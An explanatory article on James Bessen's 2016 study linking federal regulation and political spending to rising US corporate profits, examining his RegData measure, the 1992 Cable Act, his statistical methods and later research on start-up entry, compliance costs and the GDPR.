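# James Bessen's finding on regulation and corporate profits, and its use in arguments about AI rules

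## The question Bessen asked and how regulation could raise profits

In *Accounting for Rising Corporate Profits* (2016), the economist James Bessen reported that corporate political spending and the growth of US federal regulation were associated with a large part of the rise in profits and market valuations of listed American companies. Investment in research and organisation also accounted for a substantial part, but regulation and political spending mattered more after 2000.

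Bessen works at Boston University School of Law and mostly studies technology. His finding contributed to an old argument about whom regulation serves, and people have since used it in newer ones, including the claim that rules on artificial intelligence would protect the leading AI companies from competition. It matters that he measured the profits of firms already on the stock market and did not track start-ups or companies that were never founded.

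### Why profits might have risen

The stock market has valued US companies increasingly highly relative to their assets since about 1980, and their operating margins (operating profit as a share of sales) have widened since about 1990. Economists track the valuations with Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets.

Suppose it would cost $100 million to replace a company's buildings, machines and stock, and investors value the company at $150 million, so its Q is 1.5. If it sells $80 million of goods a year and spends $68 million making and selling them, its operating profit is $12 million and its margin is 15%. A Q of 1.5 ought to attract imitators, since anyone who could build the same business for $100 million would own something worth $150 million. As they arrived, prices would fall and Q would drift back towards 1. If Q stays high for decades, either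 something is keeping imitators out or the $100 million estimate of replacement cost is wrong.

That figure could easily be wrong, because balance sheets mostly leave out intangible assets such as research, brands and organisation. If the company in the example had also spent $50 million on those, a full copy would cost $150 million and its Q would be 1, leaving no excess market value to explain.

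If something keeps imitators out, the company earns an economic rent, meaning profit above what it takes to keep capital and effort in their present use. A firm that invents something earns rents for a while, and that prospect is part of why firms invent. But a firm can also get them by rent seeking, which means spending effort or money to gain rents through government decisions. Bessen uses the term broadly. In an interview with ProMarket, the website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he included lobbying, campaign spending, haggling with regulators over rates, fighting rules in court, redesigning products to suit a regulation, and running the clinical trials that a drug needs for approval. Some of this is useful to the public, as he concedes in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

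Market concentration was another possible explanation for rising profits. In 2015 the economists Jason Furman and Peter Orszag compared returns on equity across the S&P 500 between 1996 and 2014 and found signs of a widening gap between the firms with the highest returns and the rest. They also noted that the 50 largest firms had gained revenue share in three quarters of the industries in the census data, and suggested that consolidation might be part of the explanation. Bessen was reading their work when he began his own.

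These explanations have different implications for the economy. In a summary of *Accounting for Rising Corporate Profits* for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Bessen said roughly that high profits are a sign of dynamism if firms earn more because they invest more in technology, but a warning of slower productivity growth and greater inequality if they earn more because government shelters their markets.

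### Three theories of regulation

Economists disagree about why regulation exists. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. If he was right, corporate profits should rise with regulation.

The public-interest view is that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly and pollution. A price cap on a monopolist works by cutting its profits, and a pollution rule makes a factory pay for damage it used to leave to its neighbours, so profits should fall. Profits should also fall under the "tollbooth" view, which holds that officials write rules to extract rents from the firms subject to them and that the public gets nothing in return.

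Profits can therefore help distinguish Stigler's theory from its two rivals, though not the rivals from each other. Timing also matters, because high profits can lead to regulation. Bessen pointed out to ProMarket that regulators at the turn of the twentieth century attacked the trusts because the trusts' profits were so high. A comparison of industries at that time would have shown heavy regulation alongside high profits, even though industry hadn't sought the regulation. It is more informative to check whether profits rise after regulation increases.

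Even if they do, that would not establish regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. A rule written in good faith that costs every firm money can still raise the profits of some of them. Suppose the company with $80 million in sales faces a new compliance bill of $1 million a year, which cuts its profit from $12 million to $11 million. A potential rival expecting sales of $5 million faces the same bill, a fifth of its revenue, and stays away. If the rival's arrival would have forced the company to cut its prices by 3%, its profit would have fallen by $2.4 million to $9.6 million, so the rule leaves the company $1.4 million better off.

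The rule in this example has become an entry barrier, a cost that new competitors must overcome and that protects incumbents, the firms already in the market. Bessen cites a study in which pollution regulation reduced the entry of new firms into some manufacturing industries, but his own data cover only incumbents. In the Cato Institute brief, he says that his study does not identify the mechanism, and that rents might come from entry barriers, from resources diverted into rent seeking, or from something else. He adds that if barriers are the cause, one might expect large firms to gain and small ones to suffer, though this is a conjecture about firms outside his sample.

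### What RegData counts

To test this, Bessen needed a measure of how much regulation applied to each industry in each year. He took it from RegData, a database that Patrick McLaughlin and Omar Al-Ubaydli created at George Mason University. The university's Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, released it in 2012. Earlier researchers had mostly counted pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. QuantGov's *The History of RegData* explains that an agency has to publish pages there to repeal a rule, so page counts make deregulation look like more regulation. RegData instead uses the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of rules in force, which gets shorter when a rule is repealed.

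The harder problem is that a regulation often does not name the industries it affects. The first versions of RegData searched for keywords from official industry descriptions. From version 2.1, the developers instead used machine learning programs, which learned the words and phrases that go with each industry from thousands of documents known to concern particular industries. Bessen used version 2.2, which covers 1975 to 2014. For each part of the Code, a block of text on related matters, the algorithm estimates the probability that the text is relevant to a given industry. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center gives the example of a part with an 80% chance of being relevant. If that part had 10,000 words, it would add 8,000 to the industry's total.

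The 8,000 figure needs a unit. RegData's best-known measure counts "restrictions", which Ampaabeng, McLaughlin and Powers (2022), in *Census of Regulatory Restrictions*, define as occurrences of five terms: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". By that measure, federal regulation grew from about 400,000 restrictions in 1970 to more than a million in 2019. The most regulated industry in 2014 was petroleum and coal products, with 25,482. Accounts of Bessen's work usually describe this count, as ProMarket did, and the Cato Institute brief refers to an "index of regulatory restrictions".

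In the November 2016 version of the paper, Bessen uses a simpler regulation index, the total number of words weighted by the probability that they concern the industry. RegData also includes total word counts, but the user guide from QuantGov, the project's platform, treats them as a secondary measure, of volume. This matters because definitions, exemptions and procedures raise a word count just as commands do, so three pages excusing small firms from a rule count as much as three pages of prohibitions.

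Bessen argues that the most contested regulations tend to become the most complex, because firms fight over them clause by clause, so he treats complexity as a sign of rent seeking that lobbying records miss. This is plausible, and the cable industry offers some support for it, but it is an inference. A word count doesn't show who asked for the words, and rules on nuclear plants or new drugs might be long simply because the subject is difficult. Length is also an imperfect measure of complexity. RegData's developers added more direct measures, such as sentence length and the number of conditional terms, only in a later version than the one Bessen used.

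### The 1992 Cable Act

Bessen's main example is a law that Congress passed to lower cable television prices. Congress had freed 97% of cable systems from local price control in 1984. *The impact of the 1992 Cable Act on household demand and welfare* (Crawford, 2000) reports that prices rose 56% between November 1986 and April 1991, or 24% after inflation. Congress responded in October 1992 with the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act. The following April, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped the price per channel of the main cable packages. Systems that charged more than comparable systems facing competition had to cut their prices to that level or by 10%, whichever cut was smaller. The FCC expected prices to fall by 10% and households to save over $1 billion a year.

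The cap did not apply to premium channels or channels sold individually, and companies could still decide which channels went into each package. Many moved popular channels into new services outside the cap, and others rearranged their whole line-up. The commission soon found that the average bill had gone up for nearly a third of subscribers.

Crawford compared 344 cable systems in February 1992 and August 1995. Among systems that introduced new tiers above the basic package, the price of the basic package fell from $17.74 to $15.62 a month in 1992 dollars. The package also shrank from about 16 cable networks to 10, and lost more than half of the five most popular ones. More than nine in ten basic subscribers also bought the new tiers, and the basic package and new tiers together cost $23.21, almost a third more than before. Crawford warns that these differences between systems are not statistically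 significant, and his prices omit equipment charges, which the Act did reduce. He also modeled what households would pay for each network, and estimates that the Act left them no better off overall.

Bessen's claim that prices did not fall is slightly too blunt. In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of the 1992 Cable Act on Consumer Demand and Welfare*, Crawford reported moderate declines in prices, but household spending on cable, which is what matters to the companies, held up.

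Bessen added evidence on what investors thought. He compared seven listed cable companies with 2,137 other firms and found that the cable companies' Tobin's Q rose after the Act relative to the rest. Seven companies is a very small sample, and anything else that improved cable's prospects in those years would also have raised their Tobin's Q. The episode is best read as an example of how firms can get around a rule, and his argument has to rest mainly on the larger sample.

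Crawford recounts that the commission ordered a further cut of 7% in February 1994, after it saw what had happened to cable bills. A captured agency would hardly have done that, although the commission loosened its controls again from late 1994.

Bessen told ProMarket that complexity itself may help established firms extract rents, and that the story may not be a simple one of industry capturing individual regulators. An established company has lawyers and controls its product, so detailed rules leave it plenty of room to adjust. The idea is reasonable, but if rents can arise this way, a rise in profits after regulation fits Stigler's prediction without confirming his account of how regulation comes about. The cable companies also did not need the Act to keep competitors out, since most were local monopolies before it passed. They held on to their revenue under a rule meant to reduce it.

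### From draft to revision

Bessen founded a desktop-publishing company, Bestinfo, and sold it in 1993. He later turned to research on patents, where he watched large firms shape the law at the expense of start-ups. He still expected unmeasured investment in technology to explain most of the rise in profits, but he told ProMarket, "I was wrong in my prior opinion."

Bessen posted the first draft in May 2016 and summarized it that month in a *Harvard Business Review* article titled "Lobbyists Are Behind the Rise in Corporate Profits". The popular version of the finding comes from that article, but its title doesn't match the evidence well. Bessen told ProMarket that lobbying expenditure is not a very good measure of rent seeking, that lobbying and campaign money are probably a small part of it, and that the regulation index was the strongest factor in his results. In September, the Cato Institute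 published its brief, which was based on the May draft and contained the much-repeated estimate that regulation corresponded to about $2 trillion of corporate value. Bessen finished a revision on 9 November 2016.

No journal appears to have published Bessen's November 2016 working paper. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), which includes several pages of journal articles, lists the title only as Cato research brief no. 60, so the working paper remains the fullest statement of the evidence.

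## Bessen's statistical evidence from listed companies

The November 2016 version of *Accounting for Rising Corporate Profits* covers listed US companies from 1970 to 2014. Bessen first divides the long rise in valuations and margins among the factors that might have caused it, then checks whether changes in regulation come before or after changes in profits. The finding people quote comes mostly from the first step, which is an accounting exercise.

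### Dividing up the rise

Take a company with $100 million of buildings, machines and stock and $10 million worth of research. If investors value the research at cost, its Tobin's Q is 1.1. The excess over 1 is the ratio of research to tangible capital, 0.1. The natural logarithm of 1.1 is 0.095, which is nearly the same number. Bessen can therefore estimate how much investors pay for something missing from the balance sheet by relating log Q to the ratio of that thing to tangible capital:

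$$\log Q = a + \sum_j b_j \frac{S_j}{K} + e$$

*K* is tangible capital. Each *S* is a firm's accumulated "stock" of one item, such as research, advertising or lobbying, and each *b* is the coefficient for that item. *a* is a constant, and *e* is the part the formula doesn't explain. Bessen uses administrative spending as a proxy for investment in organisation. He includes political stocks in the same way, reasoning that a favourable rule is also an asset because it can bring in profits for years without appearing on any balance sheet. He adds the regulation index as a proxy for wider rent seeking.

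Bessen calculates each factor's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by the change in the factor's average over the period. The contribution therefore depends on both how strongly the factor is linked to valuations and how much its average changed.

Between 1970 and 2014, the log of Tobin's Q rose by 0.204, which means Q rose by about 23%. Regulation accounts for 0.057 of that increase in log Q, research and development for 0.037, advertising for 0.005 and administrative spending for -0.008. Regulation is the largest of the four, but it accounts for only a little over a quarter of the increase, and the four together account for less than half.

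Those figures partly reflect differences between industries that regulation may not explain. Drug companies are heavily regulated and have high valuations, but patents could explain the valuations just as well. Bessen therefore also runs the regression with industry controls, which in effect compare each industry with itself at other times. Regulation's contribution falls to 4.4 points, with a P-value of .054. This means that if regulation had no relation to valuations, chance would still produce a link at least this strong 5.4% of the time. Economists usually want that figure below 5%. The result misses that threshold too narrowly to be dismissed, but it is weaker evidence than the popular version of the finding suggests.

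The result for margins looks much stronger. Operating margins rose 2.51 percentage points between 1971 and 2014, and regulation accounts for 1.79 of them, or about 70%. A million more words of relevant regulation go with a margin 1.2 points higher (a coefficient of 0.012), so the average amount of relevant regulation must have grown by about 1.5 million words (1.79 divided by 1.2). For a company with $80 million in sales, 1.79 points is worth about $1.4 million a year in operating profit.

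The figure of 1.5 million words needs some caution. The average could have grown because agencies wrote more rules for the same industries, or because heavily regulated industries came to make up more of the stock market, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two. It also assumes that the coefficient measures an effect of regulation. If something else raised margins in the industries where rules were multiplying, the calculation would wrongly attribute that increase to regulation.

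Bessen also tested market concentration in the same analysis. He told ProMarket that the share of the top four firms in an industry explained little, and his brief for the Cato Institute reports that two measures of concentration had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with profits. He doesn't think this rules out market power, because national figures for a whole industry could miss some monopolies. An electric utility's market is local, for example, and a drug company might compete only with the makers of similar drugs.

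### Where the lobbyists went

Bessen's own accounting attributes 0.00 points of the 2.26-point rise in margins between 2001 and 2013 to lobbying, although the *Harvard Business Review* article is titled "Lobbyists Are Behind the Rise in Corporate Profits". It attributes 0.45 points to campaign spending and 0.72 to regulation, which together make up about half of the rise.

The evidence for lobbying is slightly stronger for valuations, where the link is statistically significant. But its contribution between 2000 and 2014 is 0.10 points, and log Q fell by 11.5 points over those years, so there was no rise in valuations for lobbying to explain. The starting year explains much of the fall, since the technology bubble burst in 2000. Because valuations fell, Bessen must be referring to margins when he attributes so much of the increase after 2000 to politics.

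The contribution from campaign money is due in large part to its rapid growth, because a factor that grows fast enough can contribute noticeably even with a small coefficient. In his June 2016 summary for Harvard's governance forum, Bessen wrote that spending by companies' political action committees, the funds that give money to candidates, had risen more than thirty-fold in 15 years. The regulation index for listed firms rose by nearly 50%.

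Bessen replies that lobbying and campaign spending are "tip-of-the-iceberg measures", and that the regulation index captures the rest. This argument has some merit, because lobbying budgets can be tiny compared with the gains they bring. In one study he cites, firms got back more than $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for a tax break. If returns are that large and uneven, spending would be a poor measure of influence.

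But the iceberg argument only works if the words are in the Code because firms fought over them. If Congress had passed the rules over an industry's objections and profits had risen anyway, the regression would yield the same coefficient. The visible part, at 0.00 points, also gives no way to estimate the size of the hidden part. Bessen leaves the role of lobbying unclear in the November version. A headline that matched his numbers would have put regulation first and campaign money second.

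### Banks and a few other industries

The contribution to margins also differs greatly between kinds of regulation. Banking rules alone contribute 2.83 points, more than the 1.79 points for regulation as a whole. The contribution is negative for rules on aerospace and on government procurement, meaning that more regulation goes with lower margins in those areas.

Bessen had already found in May that, among non-financial companies, most of the effect came from five industries: chemicals (including pharmaceuticals), petroleum refining, transportation equipment and defence, utilities, and communications. He called them a "rent seeking sector", and the Cato brief says that regulatory rents are not substantial in most industries. So "regulation raises profits" is too broad even as a summary of Bessen's evidence.

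The two breakdowns don't agree very well. Transportation equipment and defence was among the main sources of the effect in the May breakdown, but the contributions of aerospace and procurement rules are negative in the November one. The breakdowns divide the data differently, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but the mismatch suggests that results for single industries depend on how the analysis is set up.

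The results' heavy dependence on banking is a bigger worry. Bessen told ProMarket that Tobin's Q doesn't work for financial companies because of the structure of their balance sheets, so the valuation results can't support his finding on bank margins. The recovery from the 2008 financial crisis could also explain that finding. Bank profits collapsed in the crisis and then recovered while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was producing many new rules, so rules and margins would have risen together even if the rules had done nothing for profits.

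### Whether regulation comes first

High profits might lead to more regulation, rather than the other way around. To check for this, Bessen uses a Granger test to see whether an industry's past profits help predict its later regulation, and whether its past regulation helps predict its later profits.

Past regulation predicts profits, but past profits predict regulation only in food and drugs. Bessen summed this up for ProMarket as "when you see an increase in regulation, profits follow", and according to the Cato brief, he rejects the view that the industries with the greatest rents attract the most regulation. The exception matters because pharmaceuticals belong to one of the five industries that produced most of the non-financial effect in May, so higher profits could still be leading to more regulation in one of the areas where the finding is strongest.

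Another difficulty is that Bessen's coefficients on regulation sum to about zero. He uses regulation from each of the three previous years, and the coefficients are 0.078, -0.017 and -0.074. If regulation rises once and stays at the new level, then, leaving aside any momentum in profits themselves, profits are 0.078 higher after one year (in the regression's units), 0.061 higher after two and 0.013 lower after three.

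A Granger test can still come out positive, because it only shows whether past regulation helps to predict profits, so a short boost that later reverses would produce a positive result. But Bessen wants to explain a rise in profits that lasted for decades, and these coefficients do not show a lasting rise. They are just as consistent with a temporary gain while firms adjust to new rules, or with some error in the timing of the index.

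Rules that predict later profits also don't necessarily cause them. If officials and firms can both see that demand for an industry's product is about to grow, officials may issue new rules before the growth in demand raises profits.

### Twenty-four jumps in regulation

Bessen's most direct evidence on causation is a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. For example, if margins rise from 15% to 20% in an industry with new rules and from 15% to 17% at similar firms elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rules is 5 points minus 2, or 3 points. The method assumes that without the new rules, margins in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

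He finds 24 large increases in regulation and judges 15 of them to be substantive. Such a judgement is hard to avoid when regulation is measured by word count, since an agency can add a lot of text without changing much policy. Of those 15 increases, 12 have a positive estimated effect on profits. If regulation made no difference and each event were as likely to show a fall as a rise, there would be 12 or more rises out of 15 less than 2% of the time. That is fairly impressive, provided the events are independent and later profits didn't influence the choice of the 15. They may have influenced it, because anyone who reads up on a law to decide whether it was substantive will often learn how the industry fared under it.

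Margins rise by about 6 to 8 points after these events, or by 3.8 points when banking is excluded. For the company with $80 million in sales and a 15% margin, 6 points would raise operating profit from $12 million to $16.8 million, and even 3.8 points would add $3 million. These effects are hard to reconcile with the main regression. At 1.2 points per million words, a gain of 6 points would take 5 million new words, more than three times the growth in the average over the whole period. Bessen chose the events for their size, but unless they were that large, either the main regression understates the effect of regulation or the event study is measuring something besides regulation.

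The fifteen events also provide less evidence than the number of companies involved suggests. Bessen clusters his standard errors by firm. A standard error measures how far chance alone might have moved an estimate, and clustering by firm accounts for the relationship between one company's results in successive years. It does not account for links between companies in the same industry, and regulation varies by industry. A new fuel rule affects every oil refiner at once, as does a jump in the price of crude, so the results of fifty refiners are not independent of each other.

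Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how units were sampled and how the treatment was assigned. When whole groups receive the treatment together, researchers should generally cluster by group. This can change the standard error a great deal. In a simulated data set of about 100,000 observations in 100 groups, it was 0.004 without clustering and 0.100 with it. The smaller figure was right in that example because the simulation assigned the treatment one individual at a time, and Abadie and colleagues warn that needless clustering exaggerates uncertainty. In Bessen's study, whole industries receive the treatment together, which generally calls for clustering by industry, so his results are probably less certain than his standard errors imply.

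Another problem is that, in the full sample, the margins of the affected firms were already on a different path from those of the comparison firms before the rules arrived. The difference was large but not statistically significant. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, cautions against dismissing an earlier trend because it is not significant. Tests for such trends often have low power, meaning that they miss real differences when the data are noisy. With so few events, even a big prior trend could fail to reach significance. If the affected firms were already gaining on the others, some of their later gain would have happened without the rules.

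Similar profit trends across industries before a law wouldn't prove that the law raised profits either. The review borrows an example from the economists Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang: the average heights of boys and girls move in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but this doesn't show that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. An industry's profits can likewise start to rise just after a new law for unrelated reasons.

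According to the abstract of the November version, major expansions of regulation "increase profits significantly". The events give some support for an increase, since most of them show one and an effect remains when banks are excluded. The word "significantly" is harder to defend because of the clustering and the prior trend, and the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

### What changed between May and November

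People who cite the finding often mix figures from two drafts. In the May draft, Bessen found that firms' valuations rose 12% after major regulatory changes, compared with closely matched control groups. He described the cable companies' experience after 1992 as representative of that pattern. In the November draft, his main difference-in-differences results showed margins rising by 6 to 8 percentage points. The November figure does not revise the May figure, because margins and valuations are different quantities.

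Bessen's estimate of the cost to consumers doubled between drafts. In May, he estimated that regulation and campaign spending raised markups by about 1%, transferring $200 billion a year from consumers to firms. In November, he put the transfer at $400 billion. The first estimate implies sales of about $20 trillion. On the same sales, $400 billion would be 2%, close to the 1.79 points that he assigns to regulation in the long-run accounts for margins. Because the estimate doubled in six months, it should be given a wide margin of error, and anyone who quotes it should say which draft it comes from.

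Calling the money a transfer from consumers also assumes that margins widened because firms charged more. Paying workers and suppliers less would widen margins too, and the margin data do not separate the two causes.

The data also exclude companies that might have competed with the firms in the sample. Bessen acknowledges this limit and says he is uncertain how regulation raises profits. If rules raise profits by keeping competitors out, fewer new firms should appear in industries where regulation grew, but testing this requires data on firms that never went public.

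## Later studies of entry, firm size and other causes of high profits

If regulation raised profits by keeping competitors out, industries where rules increased should have had fewer start-ups. Several economists have tested this with RegData, the database behind Bessen's regulation index, and they disagree about whether the effect exists.

### Does regulation reduce entry?

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tried to explain why the US start-up rate had fallen. This rate, the number of new business establishments in a year as a percentage of all establishments, went from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Both expected federal regulation to be a large part of the reason. They matched RegData's count of restrictions to census data on 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, and compared each industry with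 itself over time after removing changes common to the whole economy.

They found no significant link between regulation and the start-up rate, even when they allowed for a delay of one or two years or separated rules aimed at one industry from rules that apply to many. They also tried a check that doesn't use RegData. The rate at which jobs move between establishments fell in about 73% of industries, including growing ones. The most regulated industries face more than ten times as many restrictions as the least regulated, so such a widespread decline probably has some other cause.

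Goldschlag and Tabarrok's finding and Bessen's can both be true, since established firms' margins can widen while the start-up rate stays the same. People sometimes set the two findings against each other, but Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite Bessen's paper as evidence that RegData, which they use, measures something real. Their study does weaken one explanation of his finding, that rules raised profits by deterring start-ups.

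Bailey and Thomas (2015), in *Regulating Away Competition*, reached the opposite conclusion with an earlier version of RegData. They studied 215 more narrowly defined industries from 1998 to 2011 and found that a 10% increase in regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms and 0.9% less hiring. Past regulation helped predict entry, but past entry did not help predict regulation. They clustered their standard errors by industry, a precaution missing from Bessen's paper.

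They conclude that small firms suffer more than large ones, but their figures on entry don't really show this. The estimated fall in births was larger for large firms (0.6%) than for small ones (0.4%), though the large-firm estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A better sign that rules protect incumbents is that large firms closed 0.9% less often when regulation rose by 10%, though this result is only borderline significant.

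### Why similar data give different answers

The two papers' estimates are much closer than their conclusions. In Goldschlag and Tabarrok's main estimate, 10% more regulation is associated with a start-up rate about 0.06 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.13 points lower to 0.26 points higher. Bailey and Thomas's 0.5% fall in births would lower an average start-up rate of 10.6% by about 0.05 points. That is well inside the interval, so Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data can't rule it out.

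Regulation grew by 24% over the years Bailey and Thomas studied, and they calculate that this reduced entry by 1.2%, or about 30 new firms a year in an average industry. That effect is too small to explain the long decline in the start-up rate, which fell by about 15% between 1980 and 2007. Even if Bailey and Thomas are right, Goldschlag and Tabarrok are probably also right to look beyond regulation for the main cause.

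Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, tried to settle the matter by running both models on five combinations of RegData version and industry detail. The start-up rate was not significantly linked to regulation in any of them. The number of births was negatively linked to regulation in four of the five, but significantly in only two. In the clearest comparison, which used Goldschlag and Tabarrok's RegData version and industry categories, 10% more regulation was associated with about 4% fewer births, but switching the measure from births to the start-up rate made the estimate positive and insignificant.

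Chambers and his co-authors explain this with two industries that have start-up rates of 4% and 10%. A model of start-up rates assumes that the same proportional increase in regulation lowers both rates by the same number of percentage points. A drop of 2 points would halve entry in the first industry but reduce it by only a fifth in the second. The researchers find it more natural to assume that new rules deter the same proportion of would-be founders in every industry. When they build that assumption into a model of the start-up rate, regulation has a significant negative effect, and they attribute most of the decline in dynamism over their sample period to it.

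That last claim is hard to accept on this evidence. Their estimates imply that 10% more regulation reduces the start-up rate by 0.4% to 2% of its level, depending on the data set. McLaughlin also co-created RegData, and the Mercatus Center, which released the database, published the paper. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though these connections are no reason to dismiss the paper.

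Another possible explanation is that births fall when an industry shrinks. Suppose an industry has 1,000 establishments and 100 new ones open each year. If imports cut it to 800 establishments and 80 openings a year, births have fallen by 20%, but the start-up rate is still 10%. Bailey and Thomas do not control for the size of each industry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok note that regulation grew especially fast in manufacturing, where foreign competition was also growing, so counting births could lead researchers to blame rules for losses that imports caused. Rules might also shrink the whole industry. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2022), in *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size*, found that a 10% increase in restrictions was associated with 0.5% fewer firms of every size, which looks more like the effect of a smaller industry than of a barrier to entry. Employment, however, fell only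 among small firms, by 0.6%.

In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon asked whether new firms still enter industries where profits are high. They found that a high Tobin's Q attracted new firms until the late 1990s, when entry stopped responding to it. They attribute the change to lobbying and regulation, having found that neither technology nor economies of scale could explain it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the mechanism that Bessen's finding would need, because it examines competition for high profits rather than the total number of new businesses. That total includes firms such as corner shops, which have no effect on an oil refiner's margins.

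Gutiérrez and Philippon's result could have a cause other than regulation. If more of an incumbent's market value comes from software and brands that a newcomer can't easily copy, a high Q is a weaker sign of what the newcomer could earn. Entry would then respond less to Q even without any new rules.

They also suggest that broad industry categories partly explain why the earlier studies conflict. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse say they have ruled this out, but their table is less clear. With RegData 2.2, the version Bessen used, regulation's estimated effect on births is slightly positive for broad industries and negative for narrow ones.

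### Does compliance weigh more on small firms?

An average across all firms could hide losses for small firms and gains for large ones. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, tests this by measuring regulatory costs in dollars. US agencies have to estimate what their major rules will cost. Singla found exact annual figures for 400 of about 3,000 rules, trained a machine learning model on them, and used it to extract costs for the rest. By this measure, the annual cost of complying with federal rules rose by almost $1 trillion between 1970 and 2018, an increase equal to about 5% of 2018 GDP.

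Singla then compares large and small establishments in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs double, employment rises by 1.4% at large establishments and falls by 1.5% at small ones. Among listed companies, the profit rates of the top tenth by sales rise by 1.2 percentage points, while those of the bottom half don't change. Large and small establishments followed similar trends before costs jumped, unlike the affected and comparison firms in Bessen's study of regulatory events. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration.

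This paper's much-quoted estimate is that regulation can explain 31–37% of the rise in market power. Singla calculates it much as Bessen calculated his contributions, so it too assumes that the coefficient reflects only the effect of regulation. The estimate covers only "social" regulation, such as environmental, workplace and food safety rules, because agencies do not estimate the cost of price controls, licensing or financial rules. Singla also leaves out banks and utilities, so the result doesn't depend on the banking data that Bessen's margins relied on heavily, but it can't confirm what he found in banking.

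Small firms in Singla's data pay an average of $9,093 per employee in regulatory costs, against $5,246 for large firms. Part of that gap comes from the method, which divides the cost of a rule equally among the establishments it covers, so a workshop with 5 employees is assigned the same cost as a plant with 500. Singla argues that treating costs as fixed only makes the estimated effects too small. That may be true of the regressions, but it does little to support the per-employee comparison. Small firms also had lower costs than large firms until the late 1990s, and in retail they still do.

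Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, avoid this problem by looking at what firms pay their staff to do. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million establishments from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by their most cautious definition, and 3.33% by a broad definition that includes tax compliance. By the broad definition, the total for 2014 was $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment.

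As a share of wages, compliance costs rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. For mid-sized firms, the share was about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions, which small firms lose as they grow, and the decline to economies of scale, since a large company can give the work to specialists. They found no sign that inspectors treat firms differently by size in a way that would explain the pattern.

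The two studies measure different things, which explains at least some of their disagreement. A small firm that ignores a rule, or doesn't know about it, has no compliance staff for Trebbi and colleagues to count, but Singla assigns it the full cost that the agency predicted. Trebbi and colleagues, however, leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and most outside legal and accounting help. Neither data set includes people who read the rules and decided not to start a company.

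If the regulatory burden really does peak at 500 employees, the usual view that regulation crushes start-ups needs some adjustment. A new firm may face a lighter burden at first and the heaviest one later, when it is big enough to threaten the leading firms.

Singla also studied the comments that companies send to agencies about proposed rules, and found that large firms oppose regulation in general but support rules that hurt small firms more. This is better evidence for Stigler's theory than anything in Bessen's data, because it shows what firms asked for as well as what happened to their profits. James Bailey, in a blog post also called *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, described Singla's paper as "a much better version of what Diana Thomas and I tried to do".

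### Criticism of the word count

Singla also found that the number of words in a rule did not predict what the rule would cost, which raises a doubt about the 2016 paper because Bessen's regulation index is a count of words. Bessen could reply that he uses length as a sign of rent seeking, not compliance costs, but nobody has a separate measure of rent seeking to check the index against.

Two economists who commented on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's study raised objections that apply equally to Bessen's. Beata Javorcik of Oxford pointed out that the World Bank's indicators showed no deterioration in US business regulation, while RegData showed a steep increase in regulation. She added that lobbyists might make sure a rule is ineffective, so more text would not mean more constraint. Andreas Madestam of Stockholm University objected that new technology changes both the need for rules and the number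 of jobs. Comparing each industry with itself over time doesn't remove that problem, and technology could raise profits in the same way.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok reply that RegData behaves as a measure of regulation should. It jumps for banking after the Dodd-Frank Act, agencies with more restrictions tend to have more staff, and industries where restrictions grew faster hired more lawyers. They also repeated their analysis with word counts in place of restrictions and still found no sign that regulation was an important cause of the decline. This evidence reasonably supports using RegData to rank industries, but it doesn't do much to answer Madestam's objection, which is about causes and would apply even if the measure were perfect.

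### The EU's data protection law

Most of this evidence comes from older industries and averages over thousands of rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, lets researchers study how a single rule affected a digital market from a known date. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), recording which outside vendors each site used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, sites cut their use of vendors by 15%, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Smaller vendors lost more than Google and Facebook.

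The 17% rise was measured in the first week and did not last. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. People who quote only the 17% figure leave out this reversal. The study also measures how many sites use a vendor, which is only indirect evidence about the vendor's profits and even weaker evidence about whether new vendors enter.

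Bessen himself studied the law's effect on young companies in *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (2020), a survey of AI start-ups conducted with Stephen Impink, Lydia Reichensperger and Robert Seamans. Start-ups with customers in Europe were more likely to have created a position to deal with the law or to have moved resources from other work. A compliance post is a real cost for a company with few employees. But the survey only covered start-ups that were already in business, so it doesn't show how many the law prevented or closed.

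### Other explanations for high profits

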